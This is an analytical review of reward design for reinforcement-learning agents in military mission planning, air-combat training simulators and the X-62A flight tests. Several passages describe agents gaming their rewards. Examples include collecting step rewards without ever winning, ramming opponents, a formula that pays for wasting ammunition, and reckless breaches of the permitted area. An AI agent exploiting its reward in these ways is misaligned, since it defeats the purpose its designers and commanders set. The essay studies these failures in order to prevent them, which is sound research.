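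In the jammer example, with a penalty of 10 for losing the jammer and no penalty for losing the strike aircraft, the near position scores higher than the middle one if the chance of losing the jammer there is below 40 per cent. If the true chance is 50 per cent but the simulator sets it at 35, the agent will fly in close, and inspecting the reward function will not reveal why. Engineers could look for such thresholds by training agents under several assumed loss rates. More work on the simulator is worthwhile if the agent's choice changes between 35 and 45 per cent, but not if it stays the same from 10 to 90.

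Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing a simulator's speed against its accuracy, because agents need so many practice missions. They could not say how much computing it would take to train forces of realistic size, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites. A designer short of computing time has a strong reason to simplify the simulator, and may be tempted to start with the model of the missiles.

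### Letting a commander choose the risk

Planners can set the acceptable risk as a limit instead of leaving it implicit in a penalty. Walsh and colleagues proposed this for the daily plan that assigns aircraft to attack missions. Their test problem had 50 possible missions, 20 aircraft and four refuelling tankers, and the computer scored each plan by the total value of its scheduled missions. The score left out survival and keeping aircraft in reserve for emergencies, which human planners also care about.

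To account for survival, the team suggested giving each mission a risk figure based on how close it came to enemy defences. An optimiser would find the most valuable plan whose total risk stayed under a limit. The planners would then raise the limit slightly and run the optimiser again, repeating this until they had a set of plans in which any increase in value required more risk. No plan in this set is best on both value and risk, so a commander has to choose one. Because the method limits total risk, the set can include plans like policy B.

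The proposal would cause two problems for a mission with a jammer. It fixes each mission's risk figure in advance, so the figure cannot reflect how moving the jammer makes the strike aircraft safer, even though the jammer is there to protect them. It also limits the total risk without controlling who bears it. Ten missions with a risk of 3 count the same as one mission with a risk of 30, although the single mission might be nearly suicidal for its crew.

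Even the instruction to do the most important missions first was ambiguous in the team's tests. A simple program that took missions in order of importance until it ran out of aircraft or time scheduled 19 from the top tier. An optimiser that maximised total value skipped some high-priority missions but scheduled 21 from that tier. The simple program could use a large share of its aircraft on one mission that was only slightly more important than others that needed fewer. A commander who asks for "priority targets first" may mean either plan, and whoever writes the scoring formula has to find out which.

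Extra goals do not always conflict, however. In another test, the team penalised missions that combined aircraft from different bases, a penalty that might be useful when communications are poor. The average number of bases per mission fell from 1.9 to 1.4, while the total value of the plan stayed the same. Many plans were apparently equally valuable, so the penalty only affected which of them was selected. It is worth checking whether goals conflict before debating how to weight them.

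### Who can recognise a bad plan

Designers who adjust a reward by trial and error need someone who can tell when the behaviour is wrong. Scholl and colleagues warn that people unfamiliar with military mission planning may not recognise undesirable states and behaviours, and so may be unable to write a suitable reward function. They recommend that the Air Force train AI specialists who also understand mission planning in depth.

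Some failures, such as an aircraft flying in circles, are obvious to anyone, but others look like success. Suppose an agent destroys the first missile site of the day on every run, using every available aircraft each time. An engineer who watches these missions one at a time sees a perfect record, but a military planner would ask what is left if a second site starts transmitting an hour later. The reward has no term for keeping aircraft in reserve, and watching a single simulated mission would not reveal this omission. Greater skill in machine learning would not help the engineer much, because the missing information is about the rest of the war.

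Lockheed's team in the AlphaDogfight Trials had a former pilot and an Air Force officer review its fights, which seems a sensible minimum. But experienced people can reject behaviour because it is unfamiliar. Scholl and colleagues count unusual solutions among the possible benefits of AI planning, and a reviewer who marks down every unfamiliar route would train the AI to avoid them. Because "we don't do it that way" may only describe a habit, a reviewer who objects to a plan should be able to name what it puts at risk. If the objection is that the plan leaves no reserve, the engineers can add a term for that to the reward.

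People with both kinds of knowledge are hard to find. In *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, a RAND study of such systems for higher-level military command, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) judged that the Defense Department probably lacks enough specialists in reinforcement learning and would struggle to keep those it trained, because private employers pay so well. They also found that training becomes harder to define precisely as an application gets broader. In the jammer example, the effect of a new penalty was hard to guess with only three outcomes, and a campaign has many more. They found no solution in the literature that dealt with all the difficulties of a broad military application at once.

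Human review of each plan can make up for some of this. Scholl and colleagues recommend learned planners for rerouting uncrewed aircraft, with operators reviewing the results. A planner can respond to a new threat in seconds rather than minutes, and though its route may be imperfect, operators can use the time gained to prepare a better one. Review works well when a headquarters sends out the new route, but less well when the planner is aboard the drone, which Scholl and colleagues also envisage, because the aircraft may turn before anyone has looked at the plan. Experts must then judge the planner mostly beforehand, by examining how it behaves across many simulated threats.

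Bunch and colleagues advise starting with narrow applications and suggest that distrust of opaque systems may limit reinforcement learning to processes that people already carry out. Another good reason for that limit is that people who know the process can check the agent's work. Planners who have routed aircraft around missile sites for years can tell when an agent's route is reckless, and can often say which goal the engineers forgot. If a process were too large for any person to evaluate, a high score would be almost the only evidence that the reward was right.

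## Simulated opponents for pilot training

RAND's agents only had to carry out a mission. A computer-controlled aircraft in a pilot-training simulator also has to be useful to the human who fights it, and the most useful opponent isn't always the one that wins. A Dutch group and a Swedish group have trained such opponents by reinforcement learning. In the Dutch simulations, luck often decided whether an agent was rewarded. The Swedish researchers wanted opponents with different attitudes to risk, which a single fixed reward does not produce.

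Källström, Granlund and Heintz (2022), in *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents*, asked 25 experienced fighter and test pilots what they wanted from computer-controlled aircraft. For basic training, when a pilot may be learning to operate a new sensor, they wanted predictable opponents and saw little need for challenging ones. For full missions, they wanted opponents that could exploit flaws in a trainee's tactics but would also make human mistakes. A trainee cannot learn to exploit a clumsy evasion if the opponent never makes one, so human role-players sometimes make small errors on purpose. At every stage, the pilots thought it important to be able to explain afterwards why an opponent had acted as it did. Winning is much easier to score than predictability, skill at exploiting a trainee's flaws, humanlike mistakes or explainable behaviour.

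### When luck decides the reward

A pilot can miss from a good firing position or hit with a poor shot. If an agent receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, training in these cases discourages the good decision and encourages the bad one. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) aims to correct this.

Suppose one choice succeeds 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent, and an agent tries each once. The better choice succeeds and the worse one fails 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time. The reverse happens 9 per cent of the time, and they tie in the other 42 per cent. If the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it prefers the worse choice 30 per cent of the time. After five tries of each, it still prefers the worse choice about 10 per cent of the time, and after ten, about 3 per cent.

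Choices are harder to rank when their success rates are closer. If two choices succeed 55 and 45 per cent of the time, an agent that has tried each once will pick the worse one 45 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. Luck should therefore be a bigger obstacle late in training, when the agent has stopped making its worst choices and the remaining options are similar in quality.

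Unlike a wrong weight, luck does not change which policy is best. The two choices still earn 0.7 and 0.3 on average, so an agent with unlimited practice would rank them correctly. But a learning agent keeps changing its behaviour before it has enough results. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2015 work, compares the agent to a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The gambler has to pull each arm many times to find the best machine, but the algorithm switches too soon.

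### Scoring the shot instead of the hit

Toubman and colleagues proposed that when a missile reaches its target, the agent should receive a reward equal to the missile's probability of destroying the target, whether or not that missile would have destroyed it. In the example above, the two choices would receive rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, so the agent would rank them correctly after trying each once.

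When several missiles arrive, they can earn a total reward of up to 1. In an example from the thesis, a first missile with a 10 per cent chance of success earns 0.1, and a second with an 80 per cent chance earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. A team's total is therefore its chance of scoring the first hit, which decided the fight. The new reward has the same goal as the win-or-lose reward but averages out the luck of each missile. It also favours shooting first, because an 80 per cent shot earns only 0.4 if an enemy missile with a 50 per cent chance arrives earlier.

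In the experiments, two learning aircraft fought a single opponent, which followed one of three scripted tactics or switched between them. The agents learned by dynamic scripting, a form of reinforcement learning that researchers first developed for computer games. Each agent assembles its behaviour from a stock of if-then rules, and rules that have led to reward become more likely to appear in later fights. The researchers compared the win-or-lose reward, the chance-based reward and a hand-weighted reward that mostly counted winning but also took account of time and missiles. The thesis reports these averages over the four kinds of opponent, with 150 training runs for each combination of reward and opponent:

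| Reward | Win rate after training | Fights to the turning point in learning |
|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 63.5% | 27.8 |
| Hand-weighted | 62.5% | 30.4 |
| Chance of a hit | 71.5% | 26.9 |

Correcting for luck raised the win rate by eight percentage points over the win-or-lose reward, a relative gain of 12.6 per cent. In the 2015 version of the experiment, the chance-based reward did between 10 and 19.4 per cent better than the other two rewards, depending on the opponent. However, the agents learned no faster than with the win-or-lose reward, and in the thesis the win rates separated only after the first 40 to 80 fights. Toubman suggests that the agents may still have received too few rewards early on to improve quickly. A late gain would also make sense if luck matters most when the remaining choices are nearly equally good.

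The comparison does not isolate the effect of luck, though. To use the chance-based reward, the researchers made the missiles harmless, so a fight continued after a hit. With the other rewards in the thesis, a hit ended the fight. Agents trained on the chance-based reward could therefore learn from more shots per fight, which may account for some of the improvement.

The hand-weighted reward did no better than one that only counted wins, which Toubman takes as a sign that rewards are hard to design. The researchers judged all the agents by their wins, so an agent that won slightly less often to save missiles would have looked worse even if it was doing what its reward encouraged. The formulas in the thesis also suggest another explanation. The reward was meant to treat a long, hard-fought defeat as better than a quick one, but the learning algorithm capped the penalty for a bad result, and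 even the best possible defeat scored low enough to reach the cap. Every defeat therefore had the same effect on learning, and the extra terms only reduced the reward for winning.

In a simulator, the chance-based reward adds no error, because the simulator uses the same estimated chances to decide which missiles hit. Toubman and colleagues suggest that such a reward could also help to score human pilots in training. In that use, or in any learning from real events, a wrong estimate would determine the reward regardless of what actually happened. The estimates differ widely between the two versions of the experiment. The 2015 formula gives some shots less than a 40 per cent chance of hitting, while the thesis treats the same shots as certain hits.

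The correction may be more valuable for harm than for hits. Suppose each attack has a 1 per cent risk of harming a protected person, and the agent loses 15 points if that happens. The chance that 100 such attacks harm nobody is 37 per cent, and an agent scored on outcomes would then have no evidence of the risk. If designers score the risk itself, the agent loses 0.15 points on every attack. Toubman and colleagues mention a related safety use for systems whose components sometimes fail. However, the average penalty is the same under both methods, so the correction does not fix a penalty that is too low, and the agent should end up accepting as much risk for a target as before.

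### Effective but not believable

A higher win rate doesn't make an opponent believable. Toubman and colleagues say that all three of their rewards were meant to produce optimal rather than realistic behaviour, because optimal behaviour is easier to measure. In later tests, some learned aircraft switched rapidly between attack and defence when they were attacking one opponent while another attacked them, because small movements by the other aircraft kept triggering different rules. Toubman thought this might work well in automated simulations but called it "very unhumanlike" and unacceptable in training with people.

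Toubman solved the problem without changing the reward. The new programs were finite-state machines, in which an aircraft can be in only one mode at a time and switches modes under set conditions. Sixteen serving Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot flew in teams of four against both learned opponents and opponents that professionals had written by hand, without knowing which were which. Five weapons instructors rated recordings of the fights on nine questions. Their ratings of the two kinds of opponent were statistically equivalent on six questions, and the comparison was inconclusive on one. On the other two, they rated the learned opponents as coming within a threatening range more often and reacting more often to the pilots' weapons, which Toubman interprets as a greater challenge.

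This is moderate evidence that pilots can train against learned opponents. The recordings came from only two of the teams, and the learned opponents were built from the professionals' own rules, with some variations, so much of the resemblance came from those shared rules. The test also provides no evidence about the chance-based reward, because these opponents had learned from wins and losses. Toubman would have preferred to use the chance-based reward but could not implement it correctly in that simulator at the time.

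Källström and colleagues found another kind of unconvincing flying in three agents they trained to escort intruders out of protected airspace. They rewarded the agents only for keeping a defender close to each intruder. A person then took over one of the three aircraft. Teams succeeded 80 per cent of the time both with and without a person, but the agents turned constantly while the people more often flew straight. The reward had no term for smooth flying, so nothing discouraged needless turns. The agents' controls may also have caused some of the turning, because the agents had to choose turns from moment to moment instead of selecting an intruder to follow. The experiment was small, and its three human participants were simulator engineers, not fighter pilots.

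Designers can also reward an agent for flying like a particular person. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, 2026) describes agents at Turkish Aerospace that learned to replicate an exemplary pilot's aerobatic manoeuvres for a training simulator. Cilan reports that the agents flew more precisely than real pilots. This precision is useful for demonstrating a manoeuvre, but the pilots in the Swedish survey wanted opponents that make mistakes.

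### Setting the trade-off after training

An instructor may want a cautious opponent for one exercise and a reckless one for the next. With a fixed reward, engineers would have to train two agents. *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Källström and Heintz, 2020) describes agents whose preferences an instructor can change after training.

In one simulated airstrike, an aircraft flies towards a defended target while an escort jams the defenders' radar. The jamming works best if the two aircraft line up properly before they come within range, but lining up takes time. The researchers kept time and safety as separate rewards in a vector and added a safe form of reward shaping for getting closer to the target. Before each training run, they drew a new weight at random and used it to combine the rewards. The agents could observe this weight,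 so they learned how to fly under different preferences. After training, an instructor can set the weight to change how the agents fly without changing the policy.

The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated missions at each setting, and scores closer to zero are better:

| Weight on time | Safety score | Time score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −358 | −396 |
| 50% | −400 | −350 |
| 80% | −485 | −339 |

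The dial changed the agents' behavior in the intended direction. In one example, agents on the cautious setting lined up before entering the defenders' range and finished in 179 seconds. Agents on the fast setting entered before they had lined up properly and finished in 141 seconds.

Equal increases in the weight on time did not have equal effects. Raising it from 20 to 50 per cent improved the time score by about 47 points and worsened the safety score by about 41. Raising it from 50 to 80 per cent improved time by only 11 points and worsened safety by 86. At 80 per cent, the agents would have scored slightly better by flying as they did at 50 per cent, with about −360 instead of −368, leaving out the shaping term. Results varied so much between missions that this gap may be due to chance, but it shows why engineers should check how an agent behaves at each setting instead of inferring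 it from the weight.

The quality of training also affected how much the dial changed the agents' behaviour. Källström and Heintz trained a second set of agents with an algorithm that accounted for the other aircraft's behaviour differently. Turning the dial from 20 to 80 per cent worsened these agents' safety score by 54 points and improved their time score by 9. In the first set, the same change worsened the safety score by 127 points and improved the time score by 57.

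The safety score measured how well the aircraft kept formation and aimed the jammer. Agents on the cautious setting followed this safer procedure more closely, but the published results do not include aircraft losses, so they do not show how many more aircraft would have survived.

Källström and Heintz acknowledge that designing and tuning rewards by hand is difficult and slow in complex scenarios. They had to scale the parts of the reward so that none dominated, and an instructor's dial depends on that scaling. In a separate reconnaissance task they used a simpler reward, which counted visits to three points and deducted a little for every second. Agents improved when they began with small search areas and moved on to larger ones, but not when they trained on the full area from the start, so the researchers had to design the sequence of training areas by hand.

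The dial is also limited to policies that are best under some weighted sum of the goals. In the 2022 paper, Källström and colleagues argue that a fighter pilot's preferences do not follow a weighted sum. For example, a pilot may put safety first and consider other goals only once the chance of survival is acceptable. A pilot also cares about surviving each mission, not about the average survival rate over a campaign. To give an instructor such options, engineers would need a training method that can represent these preferences and a way to adjust them.

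### Better measurement and later choice

Both groups faced goals that are hard to balance in one reward. Toubman and colleagues dropped the separate terms for time and missiles and measured the chance of winning more accurately. Källström and Heintz kept the competing goals and let the agent's user choose between them.

A better estimate of the chance of winning doesn't help an instructor make an opponent more reckless. Adjustable weights do, but they leave luck in the scores. If a risky approach loses an aircraft 30 per cent of the time, an agent that tries it once will probably survive and wrongly learn that the approach is safe, even if the weights favour caution. Designers could combine the two methods by scoring each goal on its expected result and leaving the weights adjustable, but neither group tested this.

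Neither group measured whether trainees became better pilots, which is the purpose of a training opponent. More recent work may make this easier to test. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj and Schneider, 2025) presents a system that connects trained agents to VR-Forces, a widely used defence simulator, so that people can fight agents with distinct combat behaviours in real time. An experiment could train one group against a varied set of opponents and another against a single strong one, then compare how both groups do against human pilots.

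Badly set weights in a simulator waste a training session, but adjustable weights on an armed aircraft could let somebody lower the weight on civilian harm shortly before an attack. A designer could leave the balance between speed and fuel adjustable but prevent the operator from changing the limit on harm. The range of adjustable weights would also need limits. Källström and Heintz left the most extreme weights out of training, so an agent set to either end of the scale would be using weights it had not been trained on.

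## Air-combat agents in research papers of 2024 to 2026

In most research papers on air-combat agents, the reward is a sum of hand-chosen numbers that fixes the trade-off between goals in advance. This sum can favour behaviour that the designers meant to rule out. Researchers usually judge the agents by how often they win, so a faulty trade-off can easily go unnoticed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) found that the number of publications with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title rose from three in 2017 to 38 in 2024.

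### Penalties larger than the reward for a kill

In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated fighters that fly at the same constant altitude. Each type of aircraft has one policy for fighting and another for escaping. A commander policy selects which of the two each aircraft uses and which opponent it attacks, much as Lockheed's selector chose among three policies.

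The fighting policy earns a reward for each kill. It loses reward when an opponent shoots the aircraft down, when it shoots down a friendly aircraft and when it leaves the permitted area. The team meant these penalties to outweigh the reward for a kill, and made the penalty for leaving the area the largest. An aircraft that destroys two opponents and then leaves the area should end with a net loss.

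This ordering depends on the number of opponents. The paper's reward for a kill varies, but suppose it is always +1 and a breach of the boundary subtracts 2.5. Two kills and a breach then total −0.5, while three kills and a breach total +0.5. The fighting policy trained in two-against-two fights, where no aircraft could make a third kill. It later flew in fights of up to five against five, but it was no longer learning, so the extra kills could not train it to accept a breach.

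The commander trained in three-against-three fights, and its reward has a smaller boundary penalty relative to the reward for a kill. Under its formula, two kills cancel out a breach, and three kills with one breach give a positive total. If a breach also counts as a lost aircraft, which the formula doesn't specify, it takes three kills to cancel it out. The rule that two kills should not make up for a breach therefore holds at one level of the system but may fail at the level above.

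Even where the rule holds, a net loss over the whole run does not stop an agent from risking a breach. If an aircraft with two kills is certain to destroy a third opponent near the boundary, chasing it raises the aircraft's expected reward whenever the chance of a breach is below 40 per cent (1 ÷ 2.5). The two earlier kills do not affect this threshold, because the aircraft keeps their reward either way.

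The sign of the total matters when an agent can instead avoid the fight and score 0. That is a real alternative early in training, when an agent may not yet be able to attack without flying out of the area. Avoiding the fight scores higher than reckless attacks that average two kills and a breach, but lower than those that average three kills and a breach. The same penalty could therefore make agents timid in small fights and reckless in large ones.

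A breach penalty larger than the maximum number of kills would make every run with a breach end in a net loss. But with five opponents and a penalty of 5.5, the agent would still accept an 18 per cent chance of a breach for one kill. Ranking the boundary above kills would prevent this trade, but it would have the same drawbacks that ranked goals have elsewhere.

Selmonaj and colleagues explain that they raised the boundary penalty because breaches may be rare and would otherwise have little effect on the total reward. But the penalty also determines how bad a breach is relative to other events, and their agent loses more for crossing the edge of the map than for shooting down a friendly aircraft. This does little harm in a simulator, where crossing the edge destroys the aircraft. Over real terrain, few commanders would consider crossing the boundary worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft.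 Starting more training runs close to the boundary would be a better way to teach the agent about breaches, because designers could then set the penalty according to how bad a breach is.

The reward for shooting down an enemy aircraft can be as large as the penalty for shooting down a friendly one, so one enemy kill can fully offset that penalty. The team also wanted to encourage efficient use of ammunition, but the formula as printed gives a larger reward for a kill when less ammunition remains. An agent trained on it could therefore raise its reward by wasting rounds before a kill. This may just be a misprint.

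### Fewer friendly kills and more draws

Selmonaj and colleagues' base reward penalises only the aircraft that fires on a friendly one. They also tried penalising the victim, to make both aircraft more careful. This reduced friendly fire, but fewer opponents were destroyed and notably more fights ended in draws. The team kept the base reward, concluding that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance.

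That conclusion depends on what counts as performance. A team wins when it destroys every opponent, regardless of its own losses, so an aircraft that shoots down its partner and then destroys both opponents still earns a full win. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 fights produce 60 wins and ten friendly kills under the base reward, and 50 wins and five friendly kills under the stricter one. The base reward then produces ten more wins but also five more friendly kills. The win rate is not enough to judge whether that trade-off is acceptable, because it assigns no value to the five lost aircraft.

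Another version, which gave each aircraft a share of its teammates' rewards, did worst of the three. In principle, sharing rewards encourages an aircraft to protect its teammates, because it loses reward whenever one dies. During training, the agile aircraft armed with rockets earned more than under the base reward and the other type earned less. Selmonaj and colleagues suspect that some agents became lazy, since an aircraft can collect part of the reward for kills it did not contribute to.

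The commander's reward has no term for friendly fire. The fighting policies it directs were trained with a penalty for it, which gives some protection. But the commander can send two aircraft after the same opponent, and their lines of fire may then cross in ways that were rare in the earlier training. Lockheed's engineers gave their selector its own altitude penalty for a similar reason. The Swiss commander's results are wins, losses and draws, so they would not show an increase in friendly kills.

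### Small rewards at every step

The escape policy has the simpler task of surviving and staying inside the area. Its base reward contains only penalties. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried adding a small reward for every step an aircraft stayed far from opponents, and a variant that also required high speed. Agents trained with either reward survived for slightly less time, and those with the speed requirement left the area more often. The researchers explain that an aircraft could collect so many small rewards that its total might stay positive even after an opponent destroyed it.

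This cannot be the whole explanation, because an aircraft that survives keeps collecting reward, so a positive total does not make dying better than surviving. More likely, the problem is that the extra reward favours flying fast away from opponents now, at some risk of running out of room later.

A reward at every step can also outweigh the final result when the stated weights suggest otherwise. Suppose a win pays 10, once, and a good position behind the opponent pays 0.1 at every step. The designers care most about winning, so they give the win a weight of 0.8 and position a weight of 0.2. A fight lasts at most 600 steps. An agent that wins after 100 steps earns

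0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 + 2 = 10

while an agent that holds its position to the end and never wins earns

0.2 × 0.1 × 600 = 12

The weights make winning look four times as important as position, yet the agent earns more reward by not winning. Changing the step limit or the discount factor could make winning the better choice, even with the same weights. With a limit of 300 steps, holding position would earn only 6, less than the win. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quick win would be worth about 4.2 and the long pursuit about 2.0.

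In *ACE*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano on a training environment for dogfights, Greco warns that badly structured intermediate rewards can produce agents that reliably orbit at a safe distance or chase without ever committing to an attack. Greco also reports that learning became more sensitive to details of the reward as the simulation became more realistic. A reward that works in a simple simulation may therefore need checking again in a more realistic one.

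*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* sums three reward terms with fixed weights, which the team chose by experience. One term scores the outcome at the end, one rewards an advantageous position at every step, and one penalises the closeness of an incoming missile. The weights are almost equal, with position weighted slightly more than the outcome, but a win scores far more than the best position can score in a single step. Comparing the terms' importance therefore requires multiplying each weight by the size of its term and by the number of steps over which the agent collects it.

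The evolutionary part of the method also uses this total reward. It repeatedly tries several variations of the policy and moves the main policy towards the highest-scoring one, if it is clearly better. Heron instead selected agents from its league by their wins. A variation that collects position rewards without winning could score well on total reward but would fail a selection based on wins. The published win rates suggest that this was not a serious problem here. Selecting on wins would still be an easy precaution, since the program already records them.

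### When total reward and hits disagree

*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) is another version of the pursuit-lock-launch study mentioned earlier. It reports a case in which the rewards collected along the way outweighed the result. The agent has one missile and faces an opponent that never shoots back. At every step, the agent loses reward for its distance from the opponent and for pointing away from it. It also loses reward for flying too high or too low and for launching the missile, but gains a large reward if the missile hits.

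These are some of the results against an opponent that flew in circles, averaged over the best results of four training runs:

| Method | Missile hits the opponent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method, adaptive version | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| Distributional soft actor-critic | 0% | −1,198 |
| Li and colleagues' method, linear version | 96.0% | −1,313 |
| Expert actor-based soft actor-critic | 73.5% | −1,599 |
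| Imitation of recorded flights only | 65.0% | −3,055 |

In a study by Li and colleagues, an agent that never scored a hit earned almost as much reward as one that hit 96.5 per cent of the time, and more than another that hit 96 per cent of the time. They observe that agents without a working launch policy could still follow the opponent closely, which limited the reward they lost at each step. Agents that only imitated recorded flights sometimes lost control after a mistake and drifted far away. Total rewards varied considerably between runs, so the small gaps at the top mean little, but a ranking by reward alone would still have put a method that never scored a hit second out of five. Against an opponent flying straight, the same reward clearly separated the top two methods.

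### Ramming

Li and colleagues report that their agents learned both to ram the opponent and to hit it with a missile, although ramming earns none of the success reward. They also report that missile hits earned more reward than ramming.

Ramming can remain attractive to an agent even when it earns no reward. Suppose each step deducts 1 point, a missile hit earns 80, and the run ends when either a missile or a collision brings down the opponent. A missile hit at step 100 gives a total of −20, and a collision at step 100 gives −100. An agent that has wasted its only missile and follows the opponent until a time limit of 300 steps ends with −300, so ramming at step 100 scores 200 points higher. None of the five reward terms covers the loss of the agent's own aircraft, so the collision adds no penalty.

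Withholding the success reward therefore makes ramming worse than a missile hit, but not worse than carrying on. To discourage ramming, the designers would have to penalise the loss of the aircraft, or keep deducting points for the remaining steps after a collision. In the toy case, the penalty for losing the aircraft would have to exceed 200. A penalty of 50 would still leave ramming the better choice for an agent with no missile left, even though 50 is large compared with the 80 awarded for a hit.

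Li and colleagues count only missile hits in their published success rate. This is the right choice, because including collisions would have made some of the failed methods look better. They mention that agents from two of these methods occasionally rammed the opponent in tests, but they give no rate, so readers can't tell whether agents from the preferred method ever did the same.

### Specialists with different reward scales

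*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* explicitly addresses the conflict between speed and survival. Its unarmed drone has to reach a destination quickly without letting five hostile drones detect it, and the paper argues that a single policy tends to compromise poorly between the two goals. The team trained three specialist policies: one heads for the destination and ignores threats, one plans a path around enemies, and one tries to escape once enemies have closed in.

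At each step, every specialist estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than that specialist's average for the situation. The drone takes the action with the highest advantage from any of the three. This avoids hand-written rules for switching between specialists, but they measure advantage on different reward scales, so the choice of scale can determine which one gets control. Suppose the first specialist estimates an advantage of 3 for turning towards the destination, and the third estimates an advantage of 2 for turning away. The drone turns towards the destination. If the designers had doubled every reward the third specialist trained on, its best behaviour when acting alone would be the same, but its advantage would be 4 and the drone would turn away.

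The split nevertheless seems to have helped. A single policy succeeded in 64 per cent of test runs, and the three specialists in 80 per cent. Adding a module that predicts enemy movements raised this to 88 per cent. The average exposure figure fell from 1.56 to 1.15 and then to 0.24, so both goals improved together. Each method was tested in 50 runs, so the rise from 80 to 88 per cent is four more successful runs, which could easily be luck. The fall in exposure is more convincing, although the paper describes the figure as a count in one place and a time in seconds in another.

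Selmonaj and colleagues also compared their split system with a single policy trained on fighting and escaping rewards together, and the single policy did worse. However, only the split system had staged training, so this comparison cannot show how much separating the goals contributed.

### What the papers leave out

The main results of all four studies are win or success rates. They are less consistent about the subgoals that their own reward functions penalise:

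| Study | Friendly fire | Leaving the permitted area or height | Reward terms tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Counted for the fighting policy, not for the commander | Described, but not counted separately | Several versions compared |
| Li and colleagues | No friendly aircraft | Penalised, not reported | None |
| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | No term, not reported | Counted among losses | None |
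| *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* | No friendly aircraft | Penalised, not reported | None |

A loss count that combines aircraft shot down with aircraft that flew out of the area does not show whether the agents might need better evasion or a different reward. Selmonaj and colleagues discovered the problem with their speed reward by watching recorded fights. They also saw aircraft leave the area under the fighting policy, especially when the aircraft outnumbered their opponents, and suspected too little training in lopsided fights. That seems right, because leaving already carried the largest penalty, and increasing it would not have taught the agents about situations they had never met.

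No study removed its reward terms one at a time. Two studies removed parts of their systems to see what each contributed, but those parts were training methods or prediction modules. Selmonaj and colleagues came closest, training eight versions of the commander with and without an extra reward for sensible choices of when to attack or escape. The effect of this reward on the win rate ranged from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 7.8, depending on the rest of the design, so a single test would have given a misleading idea of what the term does.

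Training time is a partial excuse for not testing the effect of each reward term. Li and colleagues needed at most 18 hours for each training run. Removing each of their five reward terms in turn, with four runs against each of three kinds of opponent, would take 60 runs, or up to 45 days on one machine and much less on several. In a more detailed simulator, the same tests could take prohibitively long. Pierron and Lahire note that Lockheed's manoeuvring policies for the AlphaDogfight Trials took nearly a month each to train.

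Other researchers could run such tests if they had the code, but only six of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire tabulate have published it. Their table compares algorithms, simulators and radar models but has no column for reward terms or friendly fire, although ten of the studies involve several aircraft on a side. The limitations they collect from the literature concern sensors, scenarios, communication and computing power, not conflict between goals. This suggests that few researchers treat such conflict as a main obstacle, though some papers may still address it.

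Removing a reward term could also mislead researchers when other terms penalise the same event, because the agent's behaviour may change little and they might wrongly conclude that the term doesn't matter. Counting friendly kills, breaches and collisions separately in every test is easier and needs no extra training. The simulator already has to detect most of these events to calculate the reward.

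## Learned controllers on a real aircraft, the X-62A

The agents in those papers flew only in simulators, where leaving the permitted area just lowers the agent's score. Since December 2022, AI agents have also flown a real jet with a crew aboard, the X-62A VISTA. The people who ran these flights relied on automatic limits and safety pilots to keep the aircraft safe, rather than on the reward function. They also taught the agents some safety rules in training.

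### A jet with over 200 limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California has long used to test flight-control systems. A 2022 upgrade let it run machine-learning software. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, agents flew it in 12 tests against simulated opponents that December. Some of the agents came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme that had included the AlphaDogfight Trials. In September 2023, ACE's agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights in all.

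The Air Current, an aviation news site, describes the aircraft's main protection, a set of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s. The trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that these limits are stricter than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The safety pilots can also disconnect the controller.

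The automatic part matters because a person may be too slow. Kohler reports that the jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, jets heading straight for each other would have met in just over a second.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every such flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. That judgement did not depend on proof that the agents were safe, since the school called them "completely unproven robots" and kept the trips in place. But each trip ends the test, so an agent that keeps causing trips is of little use, and the ACE teams had to change the training as well.

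### How safety rules entered training

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said at a briefing in April 2024 that its early simulations had no rule about how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The teams added the rule before the live flights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the early agents had not learned the combat training rules either.

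Neither the Air Force nor DARPA has explained whether the rules became reward terms, limits on the agent's commands or conditions that ended a run. If the agent only lost points for overloading the aircraft's structure, it would still do so for a shot worth more than the penalty.

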